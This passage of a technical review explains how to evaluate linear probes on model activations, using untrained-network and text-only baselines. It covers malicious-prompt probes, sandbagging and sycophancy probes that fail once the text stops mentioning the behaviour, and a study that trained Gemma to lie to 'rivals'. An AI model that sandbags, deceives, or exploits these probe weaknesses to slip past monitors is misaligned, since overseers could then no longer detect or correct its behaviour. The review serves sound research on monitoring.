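Layer choice matters because a team that tries twelve layers has twelve chances of a lucky score. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six models of electrical recordings from the brain. Picking the layer by its test score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. When they picked it on separate validation data, untrained networks matched or beat trained ones for half of the models on recognising sleep stages and emotions. The pattern of scores across layers should also be compared with that of an untrained network. In Jeon, Cho and Suh's own model, a probe for imagined hand movements reached an AUROC of 0.708 at an early stage and only 0.507 at the output, but the untrained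 version had the same early peak.

### Which untrained features to use

"Untrained" can mean several things, and each version removes something different from the trained model.

| Source of the features | What it keeps | What a lead over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's embedding layer | Which token is present | Later layers add something, such as context |
| Random nonlinear projection of the embeddings | The token, plus the width of the layer | The gain needs more than extra features |
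| Same architecture at its initial weights | The architecture | Training made the property easier to read |
| Trained weights redrawn at random, with each matrix's mean and variance preserved | The architecture and the size of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| The same, but with the trained embeddings kept | Also what the embeddings learned | The layers above the embeddings learned something relevant |

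In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used most of these versions to test sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features that are each rarely active. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models whose initial weights are public. On the usual quality measures, autoencoders for the random models often scored about as well as those for the trained models. Scores for models with redrawn weights were closer to those for the trained models than scores for models at their initial weights were, possibly because training changes the overall size of the weights. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. Scores for automatic explanations of the features then fell to near chance, which confirmed that this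 measure can give low scores.

Random weights also differ from trained ones in many ways. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to separate these differences in image networks by copying one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer. They measured how well a decoder could reconstruct the layer's input from its output. Copying the directions in which the trained weights act improved reconstruction over a fully random layer in 11 of 13 models, while copying how strongly the weights stretch each direction tended to worsen it. A random baseline can therefore be too high or too low depending on which properties it shares with the trained network, so it is safer to report more than one kind, with several random draws of each.

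### Why random features work

Take again the square whose opposite corners share a label, which no linear probe on x and y can find, and add a single untrained unit with arbitrary weights,

f = max(0, 0.8x + 0.6y − 0.5)

which equals 0 at (0, 0), 0.1 at (0, 1), 0.3 at (1, 0) and 0.9 at (1, 1). The combination 2.2x + 1.4y − 4f is then 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at the other two corners, so a linear probe that also sees f reads the label perfectly. The weights 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 had nothing to do with the label. Almost any unit that is on at some corners and off at others would have worked.

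A classical result about random features generalises this. Imagine an unlimited supply of random nonlinear features ψ(x, ω), where x is the input and ω stands for a feature's random weights. Suppose we can write the property z as a weighted average over all of them:

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x, ω)

A property that changes smoothly with the input can have this form with modest values of β, while an intricate one needs very large values. Now draw only d features at random and average over those:

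ẑ(x) = (1/d) × [β(ω₁) ψ(x, ω₁) + … + β(ω_d) ψ(x, ω_d)]

This is a linear probe on the d features, with weights β(ωᵢ)/d. Like any sample average, it gets closer to the full average as the sample grows. If no feature exceeds K in size and the mean square of β is b², the expected squared error is at most K²b²/d. With 1,000 random features and K = 1, this bound is 0.01 when b² = 10. When b² = 1,000, the bound is 1, which is useless for a property whose variance is 1.

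The result shows that good weights exist, but they still have to be learned from a limited number of labels. The result also fits what untrained networks do well elsewhere. In an earlier test with drawings of a single face, Kutluozen and colleagues found that untrained DINOv3 matched the trained model on the position and size of the face and the colour of its skin, with an R² above 0.85. For the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth and the colour of the eyes, the untrained network reached at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 after training. Similarly, Wieting and Kiela found that random sentence encoders nearly matched trained ones when a task depended on which words were present, and fell furthest behind on tasks that depended on word order.

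### Recoverable or dominant?

If random features can make a property linearly readable, a probe can succeed on two kinds of representation. The property may account for most of the variation in the activations, or it may be one of a vast number of things a probe could read from a rich set of features. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first kind a linear world model, meaning that the activations are roughly a linear map of the chosen properties plus a small remainder. They propose three diagnostics to distinguish the two kinds.

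The first, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around and predicts the activation from the properties. Write h for the activation and z for the list of true property values. Then

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

where E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the matrix and the constant vector that make the prediction error smallest. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the properties linearly explain. Its maximum depends on how the variance is spread. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest, then r independent properties can explain at most (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) divided by the sum of all the λ. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a fraction of this ceiling.

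The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures how much of the r leading principal components the properties explain, after each component is rescaled to the same variance. This shows whether the properties line up with the main directions of the activations. The third, out-of-distribution generalisation, tests whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

They first tested the diagnostics in a simulation with known answers. Each input was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. They passed it through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network. When the network's weights were random, "forward" R² for recovering the two numbers rose to nearly 1 by a width of about 100, while reverse R² stayed near 0.2. They then trained networks of width 1,024 to output the two numbers. Reverse R² was 0.99 with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it.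 Forward R² was 1.000 in both cases, so the usual probe couldn't distinguish these networks from each other or from the random one.

The tests of pretrained image models used 10,000 scenes of four people and two animals, each drawn in two visual styles with the same layout. The table gives results for the twelve position coordinates, first for the trained network and then for its untrained counterpart. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

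| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

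The first three are transformers, and they fall between the two extremes. Training raised reverse R² roughly eightfold or more, yet the positions explain less than a third of what they could. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, trained models reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling and untrained ones about 0.1. ResNet-50, an older design, is the odd one out, since its untrained version recovers positions slightly better than the trained one. (Kutluozen and colleagues leave it out of their counts because its untrained version keeps default normalisation settings that don't suit the images.)

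A linear probe on the raw pixels, with each image shrunk to 32 by 32, reached a forward R² of 0.995 on these scenes, higher than for any network in the table. The comparison isn't equal, because this probe had 3,072 inputs and the probes on most of the networks had 768. Even so, it is hard to credit a network with making positions linearly readable if they were already linearly readable in its input.

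Neither a high nor a low reverse R² shows whether a network has learned anything. On dSprites, a set of images that each show one simple shape on a plain background, trained DINOv3 recovered the shape's properties better than an untrained copy did (forward R² of 0.42 against 0.16), but its reverse R² was much lower (0.09 against 0.61). The untrained copy had a high reverse R² because its activations varied along only about two directions, which happened to follow simple facts about the image, such as the shape's position.

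A low reverse R² doesn't refute linear recoverability either. Suppose an activation has ten numbers. The first is exactly the property we want, with variance 1, and the other nine are unrelated to it, each with variance 3. A forward probe reads the first number and gets an R² of 1. The property accounts for 1 of the 28 units of total variance, so reverse R² is 0.036. The ceiling is 3/28, or 0.107, so the property reaches only a third of the maximum.

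Most properties that people probe for in language models probably resemble this example. If a model keeps track of grammar, topic, style and thousands of facts, whether a statement is true can't account for much of the model's variance. The diagnostics also give low scores to properties that a network represents faithfully along a curve, or that matter only on rare inputs. They are useful as evidence against the stronger claim, sometimes inferred from probe accuracy alone, that a property is one of the main axes along which the model organises its inputs.

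### Testing the word "linear"

A linear probe's success shows that a linear readout works, but a nonlinear one might work much better. A team can compare them by training both kinds of probe on the same activations, with the same examples and the same number of settings tried, and then repeating this on an untrained copy of the network. Suppose the linear probe scores 0.90 on the trained network and 0.60 on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probe scores 0.91 on both. The information was available before training, and training made it linearly readable. If the nonlinear probe instead scored 0.99 on the trained network, calling the representation linear would ignore a good part of the information that only the nonlinear probe can read.

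A nonlinear probe that fails to do better is weaker evidence, because it may have overfitted. Spiridonov and colleagues reduced this risk by starting their nonlinear decoder at the best linear solution, with an added hidden layer that initially contributed nothing, and by stopping training early. For layers that map their input to fewer dimensions, wider decoders kept recovering more. But in 18 of 20 cases, the choice of decoder didn't change whether the trained or the random layer scored higher.

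In some settings the linear probe does seem to be enough. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) probed two image models and an audio model for categories of objects and sounds, and a nonlinear probe improved on logistic regression by at most 0.007 in AUROC. That comparison doesn't show how much either probe's score depends on the network's training. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) reports on this for networks that classify events in particle detectors. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, the linear probe's gain on an untrained network, over always guessing the most common class, was larger than its further gain from training the network. With a nonlinear probe, the same was true in 14 of the 16.

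### Measuring what the baseline lacks

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can mislead when the baseline and the probed layer contain different information. Suppose a baseline that uses only a word's identity tags 94% of the words in a text correctly, and a layer encodes the part of speech only for the other 6%, which are ambiguous. A probe on that layer alone might tag 30% correctly. The difference is −64 points, even though the layer encodes the part of speech of the words the baseline gets wrong.

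Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. Write B for the baseline features, h for the activation and [B; h] for the two lists joined end to end. The gain is

score on [B; h] − score on [B; 0]

where the zeros fill the place of the missing activation. In the example, a probe that sees both sources could reach 100%, for a gain of 6 points. If the score is the average log-probability of the correct labels, the gain estimates the usable information about the property that h adds to B.

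Hewitt and Liang had suggested that ELMo's first layer did better than its second on parts of speech because a probe can identify the word more easily from the first. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, with ELMo's word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's result gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's lead came from information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, subtraction suggests that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that most of the information that fades was already available from the word, and that the information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

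The baseline B can also be the activations of an untrained twin. The gain then measures what training added in linearly usable form. Zeros are a weak placeholder for this comparison because they give the second probe no information, while random features can help a probe a lot. Activations from another untrained network would match the budgets better.

Such a test could be informative even in the drug-discovery case. Two probes that explain 58% and 59% of the variance in drug-likeness may explain the same variance or partly different variance, and their separate scores don't show which. If a probe on both networks together reached an R² of 0.70, and one on two untrained networks stayed near 0.58, training would have added information that comparing the separate scores didn't reveal.

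## Would the words of the prompt be enough?

A probe can also score well because the words of the prompt are enough to predict the label. If the malicious prompts in a dataset often contain the word "bomb" and the harmless ones never do, searching for that word will find many of the malicious ones. A text-only classifier measures how well such cues predict the label. Researchers train and test it on the same examples as the probe, but give it the input text instead of the model's activations. It runs in seconds on a laptop, so it is the natural first check on any probe for the content of a text.

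### Classifying a prompt by counting

The classifier's input is a count of how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the prompt. Some teams also count pairs of neighbouring words, or short runs of characters, which capture word endings and spelling variants. A common weighting called TF-IDF gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, such as "the". Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, just as it learns one weight per entry of an activation.

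Naive Bayes is simpler still. For each word, it divides the word's share of all the text in malicious training prompts by its share in harmless ones. It then multiplies the ratios for the words in a new prompt, as if words occurred independently:

odds of malicious = prior odds × product over words of P(word | malicious) / P(word | harmless)

Naive Bayes can flag a harmless prompt such as "How can I kill a Python process?" In a hypothetical training set, malicious and harmless prompts are equally common, so the prior odds are 1. "How" is twice as common in the malicious prompts, "kill" is 40 times as common, "Python" is a tenth as common, and "process" is a quarter as common. The other words are neutral. The odds that the prompt is malicious are therefore 2 × 40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2, a probability of 0.67. If "person" is also neutral, "How can I kill a person?" gets odds of 80, so the classifier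 ranks the two prompts correctly but flags both. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of word counts, so naive Bayes has the same form as a linear probe, with word counts in place of the activation.

For a fair comparison, the text-only classifier needs all the text through the probed token, including any system prompt, because the activation can depend on all of it. It also needs a reasonable amount of tuning, because the probe's layer is usually chosen as the best of many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several combinations of word statistics and classifier and kept the best, which still did much worse than the study's probe on the evaluation datasets.

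A probe on the model's embedding layer is closely related to a word counter. Suppose the probe reads the average embedding of the prompt's n tokens, where token i has the embedding eᵢ and occurs cᵢ times. Its score is

w·h + b = (1/n) × [c₁(w·e₁) + c₂(w·e₂) + …] + b

This is a weighted sum of token counts, in which token i has the weight w·eᵢ. Tokens with similar embeddings get similar weights, so the probe can respond sensibly to a word that never appeared in its training data, which a classifier trained on word counts can't do. Neither uses word order or context. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which probed a language model for ten emotions, word counts gave 54.6% accuracy and a probe on the embeddings gave 54.5%. A probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%, so about nine points depended on something the later layers computed.

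### Probes for malicious prompts

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against probes on these grounds. The researchers trained probes on the last token's activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one public collection of malicious prompts, such as AdvBench, with one collection of ordinary requests, such as Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. Naive Bayes, trained on the same splits with counts of words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most combinations. The researchers used at most 500 prompts from each collection and held out a fifth, so the difference between 99% and 95% is about eight prompts.

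This shows that the datasets are easy to separate by their words, but the probes may have separated them another way. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful terms in the prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. The researchers then had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts to change their form while keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data.

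| Model and malicious collection | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

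The probes mostly gave the same output when "bomb" became "bread", whereas a pure keyword counter would have changed its output. So on these prompts the probes relied more on the form of the request than on its alarming words. Alarming words did matter on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts deliberately contain words like "kill". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of those prompts. Form, vocabulary and harm all went together in the training data, so nothing in it could have trained the probes to rely on harm rather than on the other two.

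The cleaning step may have turned some prompts into strange text, unlike anything in the harmless collection, and a probe could flag them for that reason. Wang and colleagues' instructions asked GPT-4o for replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Rephrasing would remove the strangeness along with the form. It also moves the prompts towards the style of a language model, and a language model wrote Alpaca's instructions too. It would be useful to test the probe on rephrased versions of the original harmful prompts as well. If the probe stopped flagging those too, its answers would have depended on form alone.

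Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. But they report these results only for the original collections, where the probes did just as well, so the test doesn't show that the models would have done better than the probes on the cleaned prompts.

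### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Wang and colleagues found much the same failure with logistic regression and a small neural network, and concluded that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Results from probes with different training data suggest otherwise. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself. Its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the unsafe counterpart "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by the kind of ambiguity, such as figurative language, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. The text-only classifiers used the same splits.

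| Classifier on XSTest | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompt length only | 0.508 |
| Single words | 0.679 |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 |
| Runs of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 |
| Linear probes on four base models | 0.878 to 0.931 |

The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and they were ahead in all eight groups for each of the four models. They had clearly learned something that word and character counts couldn't provide.

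Part of the probe's advantage over the text-only classifier could still come from information about which words are similar, rather than about what the prompt requests. The classifier learned from about 400 short prompts, so it can't relate "assassinate" to "kill" unless it has seen both. The language model learned such similarities from far more text before the probe was trained. A probe on the embedding layer, which represents individual words without their context, would help separate these two explanations.

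Tsatsos then applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. It has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labelled safe and 655 labelled toxic, with labels from the benchmark's own moderation. The text-only classifier's AUROC fell to 0.640 and the probes' to between 0.669 and 0.840, which left the probes ahead by 0.03, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful but at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so they were responding at least partly to the appearance of harm.

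The same probes reached an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998 when Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with the Alpaca instructions. If those had been the only harmless prompts in the test, the probes would have looked nearly perfect. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a probe improves on the text alone using prompts whose words don't reveal the label, preferably from more than one source.

### Equal scores and different cues

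Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but rely on different cues. Suppose a probe and a text-only classifier each get 900 of 1,000 prompts right. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Nearly the same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 895 | 810 |
| Only the probe right | 5 | 90 |
| Only the text-only classifier right | 5 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 95 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, the classifiers disagree on 180 prompts, and reading those prompts can show what each classifier responds to. For example, the probe might be right about harmless questions with alarming words, and the text-only classifier about harmful requests with unusual grammar. Even classifiers of the same kind normally disagree on some prompts. A team can estimate how many by training two text-only classifiers on different halves of the training data and counting their disagreements.

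Agreement between the two classifiers is harder to interpret, because they can rely on different cues and still give the same answers if those cues coincide throughout the test set. When both classifiers are almost perfect, there are also hardly any disagreements to examine. To fix this, one can find or write prompts on which the cues lead to different answers.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained mean-difference probes on five models using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and trained two text-only classifiers on the same 200 requests. He then tested them all, without retraining, on a broad set of new requests and on 70 matched pairs. The two requests in each pair share a topic and are phrased similarly, but only one is harmful.

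| AUROC | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character counts | 0.987 | 0.567 |

On the matched pairs, the text-only classifiers do little better than chance, while the probes still rank requests moderately well, though much worse than on the broad test. The probes must therefore have picked up some information that the word counts missed. The broad test alone could suggest that the probes only detect keywords, because they beat the text-only classifiers there by at most 0.023.

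The pairs also contained verbal cues. When Schwarz trained the word counter on some of the pairs and tested it on the others, its AUROC rose to 0.955. Probes trained in the same way reached 0.980 to 0.995, but a separate test found no reliable gain from activations over the text features. Matching prompts by topic and phrasing evidently leaves regularities that a classifier can learn. A team that trains a probe on matched pairs therefore needs to train a text-only classifier on them as well, because one trained on other data would understate the verbal cues in the pairs.

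Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts, but Schwarz's probes, which had similar training data, flagged at most 1.2% of them. The two studies used different layers and tokens and different ways of setting thresholds, so how much a probe relies on alarming words seems to depend on such choices.

Conditional probing, with word counts as the baseline, shows more directly than separate scores what the activations add to the words.

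### Taking the telling text away

Another approach is to remove the suspected cues and see how much of the score remains. This matters most for probes meant to detect how a model is behaving, because the text often includes a description of the behaviour. In a typical test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), the system prompt contains an instruction to underperform, so a probe could succeed just by recognising that instruction.

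Boxo and colleagues (2026), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out the tokens that gave the behaviour away, in the system prompt or in the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38 across settings. They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias (0.74 in the unfiltered tests) and 0.51 for sandbagging (0.89 in the unfiltered tests).

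With an AUROC of 0.51, the sandbagging probe was essentially guessing once the text no longer mentioned the behaviour. That is a serious problem for a monitor, since people worry most about models that hide their behaviour. Some of the drop could come from the additional training, which changes the model's activations as well as its text. Filtering is also hard to do cleanly. If a team only discards the activations at the tokens that reveal the behaviour, later activations may still contain information from those tokens. If it deletes the text before the model reads it, the behaviour may disappear too, and a low score would then be correct.

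*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a more drastic result for probes that detect malicious intent. When the researchers removed the most predictive words from the prompts, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. They took this as evidence that the probes rely on surface cues. The probes clearly did depend on the removed words, but their scores still carried a signal. An AUROC below 0.10 means that they ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than nine in ten pairs, whereas scores with no signal would give 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score would bring the AUROC above 0.90.

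A simple keyword counter shows how such a reversal could happen. Suppose every malicious prompt contains three alarming words, 90% of harmless prompts contain one, and the remaining 10% contain none. Counting alarming words gives an AUROC of 1.0. If someone deletes these words from the malicious prompts only, those prompts all score below 90% of the harmless prompts and tie with the rest, so the AUROC falls to 0.05. Deleting the words from both classes would make every prompt tie, for an AUROC of 0.5. A team that removes words should therefore edit both classes in the same way. It can also refit the probe on the edited prompts to see whether the activations still distinguish the classes, and refit a text-only classifier to check whether the deletions themselves left a pattern that separates them.

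*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes training probes on pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. In a small pilot, this made the probes considerably more robust on such pairs.

### When words are the right evidence

We should sometimes expect a text-only classifier to match a probe. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) examines probes for the operations a model carries out as it reasons in writing. Across all operations together, the probes beat the best word-count classifier in each of three models. The main exception was decomposition, the step of breaking a problem into parts, where word counts did slightly better. Writers and models tend to mark this step with stock phrases, which are good evidence for it. The probe may still have found the right property, but its score gives no reason to think the model represents decomposition apart from the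 language that expresses it.

Other properties involve the meaning of a request, so a probe should do better than text-only methods when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests this on 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer about what the query requires. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of requirement. They were 79% accurate overall, compared with about 62% for two stronger text-only methods, one of which used sentence embeddings from a separate neural network.

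A large enough language model that reads the prompt is also a text-only classifier, and it may understand the request as well as the probed model does. A probe that only matches its score could therefore still be detecting more than superficial features of the text. Word counts are the right baseline for testing whether a probe detects more than vocabulary, and a strong language model is the right one for testing whether a probe makes a better monitor.

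For properties of the model's own behaviour, the text-only score shows how predictable the behaviour is from the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, counts a probe as evidence only to the extent that it beats the strongest of four classifiers that use the question and facts about it, such as its subject area. He asked three small models 784 factual questions and probed them just before they answered. In Qwen3 1.7B, the probe for whether the answer would be correct led by about three percentage points or less, which was within the variation between test splits. For whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the lead was 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, again within the noise. (Kazei notes that choosing the best of 29 layers inflates these margins slightly.)

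He explains the difference by saying that a refusal is the model's own decision, so its activations must encode it by the time it starts to answer. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. The probe's lead for correctness was larger on two other sets of questions, where the probe on Llama beat the text baseline by 21 to 25 points.

Kazei also probed for whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. The probe was 98.2% accurate, but the text alone was enough for 94% to 95% accuracy, because nearly every such question mentions a year.

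## What if two properties agree throughout the training data?

Nearly every question about recent events mentions a year, so a probe that detected only years would look like a probe that detects recent events. The same can happen with any nuisance variable that correlates with the label, whether or not counting words would reveal it. Suppose a team collects 1,000 prompts for a probe that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and most of the tests happen to be multiple-choice questions.

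| | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 450 | 50 |
| Ordinary use | 50 | 450 |

Format and label agree on 900 of the 1,000 prompts, so a probe that detects only the format is 90% accurate. It does just as well on a random held-out sample, which has the same mixture. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a test set with equal numbers in all four cells, and to 0% on the two cells where format and label conflict. A probe that detects whether the prompt is a test would score 100% on all three. One easy control is therefore to report accuracy for each cell. Another is to compute AUROC separately for multiple-choice and free-form prompts, since a probe that detects only the format gets 0.5 in each group.

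### Which of the two does a probe follow?

The 100 conflicting prompts are evidence in favour of the right property, but a probe may still follow the wrong one if that one moves the activations more. To see this, write the activation as

h = m + t·u + f·v

where t is +1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use, f is +1 for multiple choice and −1 for free-form, and u and v are the directions in which the two properties move the activation. If t and f agree in a share κ of examples, let ρ = 2κ − 1, which is 0.8 here. Tests then average m + u + ρv and ordinary prompts average m − u − ρv, so the mean-difference direction is proportional to u + ρv. If u and v are at right angles, a free-form test prompt gets the score

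(u + ρv)·(u − v) = |u|² − ρ|v|²

measured from the midpoint between the classes. The probe gets this prompt right only if the score is positive. If format moves the activation three times as far as being a test does, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 9 = −6.2 in units of |u|², which is badly wrong. Agreement between format and label would have to fall below 56% before the probe classified such prompts correctly. With equal numbers in all four cells, ρ is 0 and format drops out of the direction.

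Logistic regression can do better, because it can move the boundary to accommodate the conflicting prompts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, it has another way to fit them. It can use format for the 900 easy prompts and memorise the other 100 from unrelated dimensions. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why the usual penalty on large weights encourages this. If we rescale the activations so that every principal component has variance 1, and write qₖ for the weight on component k after rescaling, the penalty becomes proportional to

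q₁²/λ₁ + q₂²/λ₂ + …

where λₖ is the component's original variance. A component with 25 times the variance costs a twenty-fifth as much to use, whatever it represents.

They simulated this with 1,000 training examples, a nuisance variable on five times the scale of the intended one, and 90% agreement between the two. On data with 50% agreement, ordinary logistic regression got steadily worse as they added noise dimensions. Whitening, which rescales the activations to give every component equal variance before fitting, made the probe almost perfectly accurate as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. On photographs where bird type correlates with background, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points in the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. It made no significant difference on sentence pairs where the nuisance variable was the presence of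 a negation word, possibly because negation words don't account for much variance. Whitening needs no labels for the nuisance variable, but it assumes that this variable moves the activations more than the intended property does.

The same problem can arise when the whole network is trained. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) changed 90% of the training texts so that capital letters revealed the correct label, then fine-tuned two small language models on them to classify sentiment. The models were 14 and 17 percentage points less accurate on texts without this cue than on texts with it.

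### A truth probe that scores 0.006

If two properties agree in every training example, more data of the same kind can't separate them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game with this structure. The system prompt contains a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so the letter the model must output doesn't reveal the bit. After training, the model gave a false answer on every rival trial and a true one on at least 99.8% of ally trials.

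| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, flag is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 0 | 0 | 1 |

Jayabahu trained probes to predict the true bit from the final layer's activations at the last token before the answer. Probes trained only on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs of the model. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations.

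Someone who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But on ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training a probe for the other. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose bit is 0. Then

AUROC for the true bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

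AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

because the prescribed answer swaps the positives and the negatives. One of the three outcomes must occur, so the two AUROCs sum to 1. The truth probe that scores 0.006 is also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.994. As with the malicious-intent probes whose AUROC fell below 0.10, a score this low is itself a sign of information about the bit.

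The probes trained on both kinds of trial aren't simply the ally-trained ones with the sign reversed. In the four models where Jayabahu compared them, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, and reversal would make it negative. Nor could a linear probe get the bit right on both kinds of trial by reading only the prescribed answer and the user's role. The bit depends on those two in the same way as the label depends on the coordinates of the square whose opposite corners match. (Jayabahu did not keep the scores on ally trials, so there is direct evidence of success only for rival trials.)

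The identical labels don't determine which property an ally-trained probe follows. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. The layer matters too. In the models Jayabahu plotted whose final-layer probes reversed, ally-trained probes at earlier layers reached 1.000. This may be because the bit moved the activations more in those layers and the answer moved them more near the output, but Jayabahu didn't test that.

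A second experiment shows that validation on similar data can't establish which property a probe tracks either. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions to deceive rivals, worded in 15 ways, and trained a probe on only the ally trials of one wording. Without refitting, this probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials across the other 14 wordings. Probes refitted to the ally trials of each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but the original probe scored 0.986 on rival trials and the refitted one 0.080. A team with only the refitted scores might have concluded that this wording made the model suppress the truth.

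The main result has two large limitations. The prompt states the bit, so the probe trained on both kinds of trial may be detecting a copy of the prompt. That probe also had about 700 training examples, while the ally-only probe had about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment shows that the bit is linearly recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

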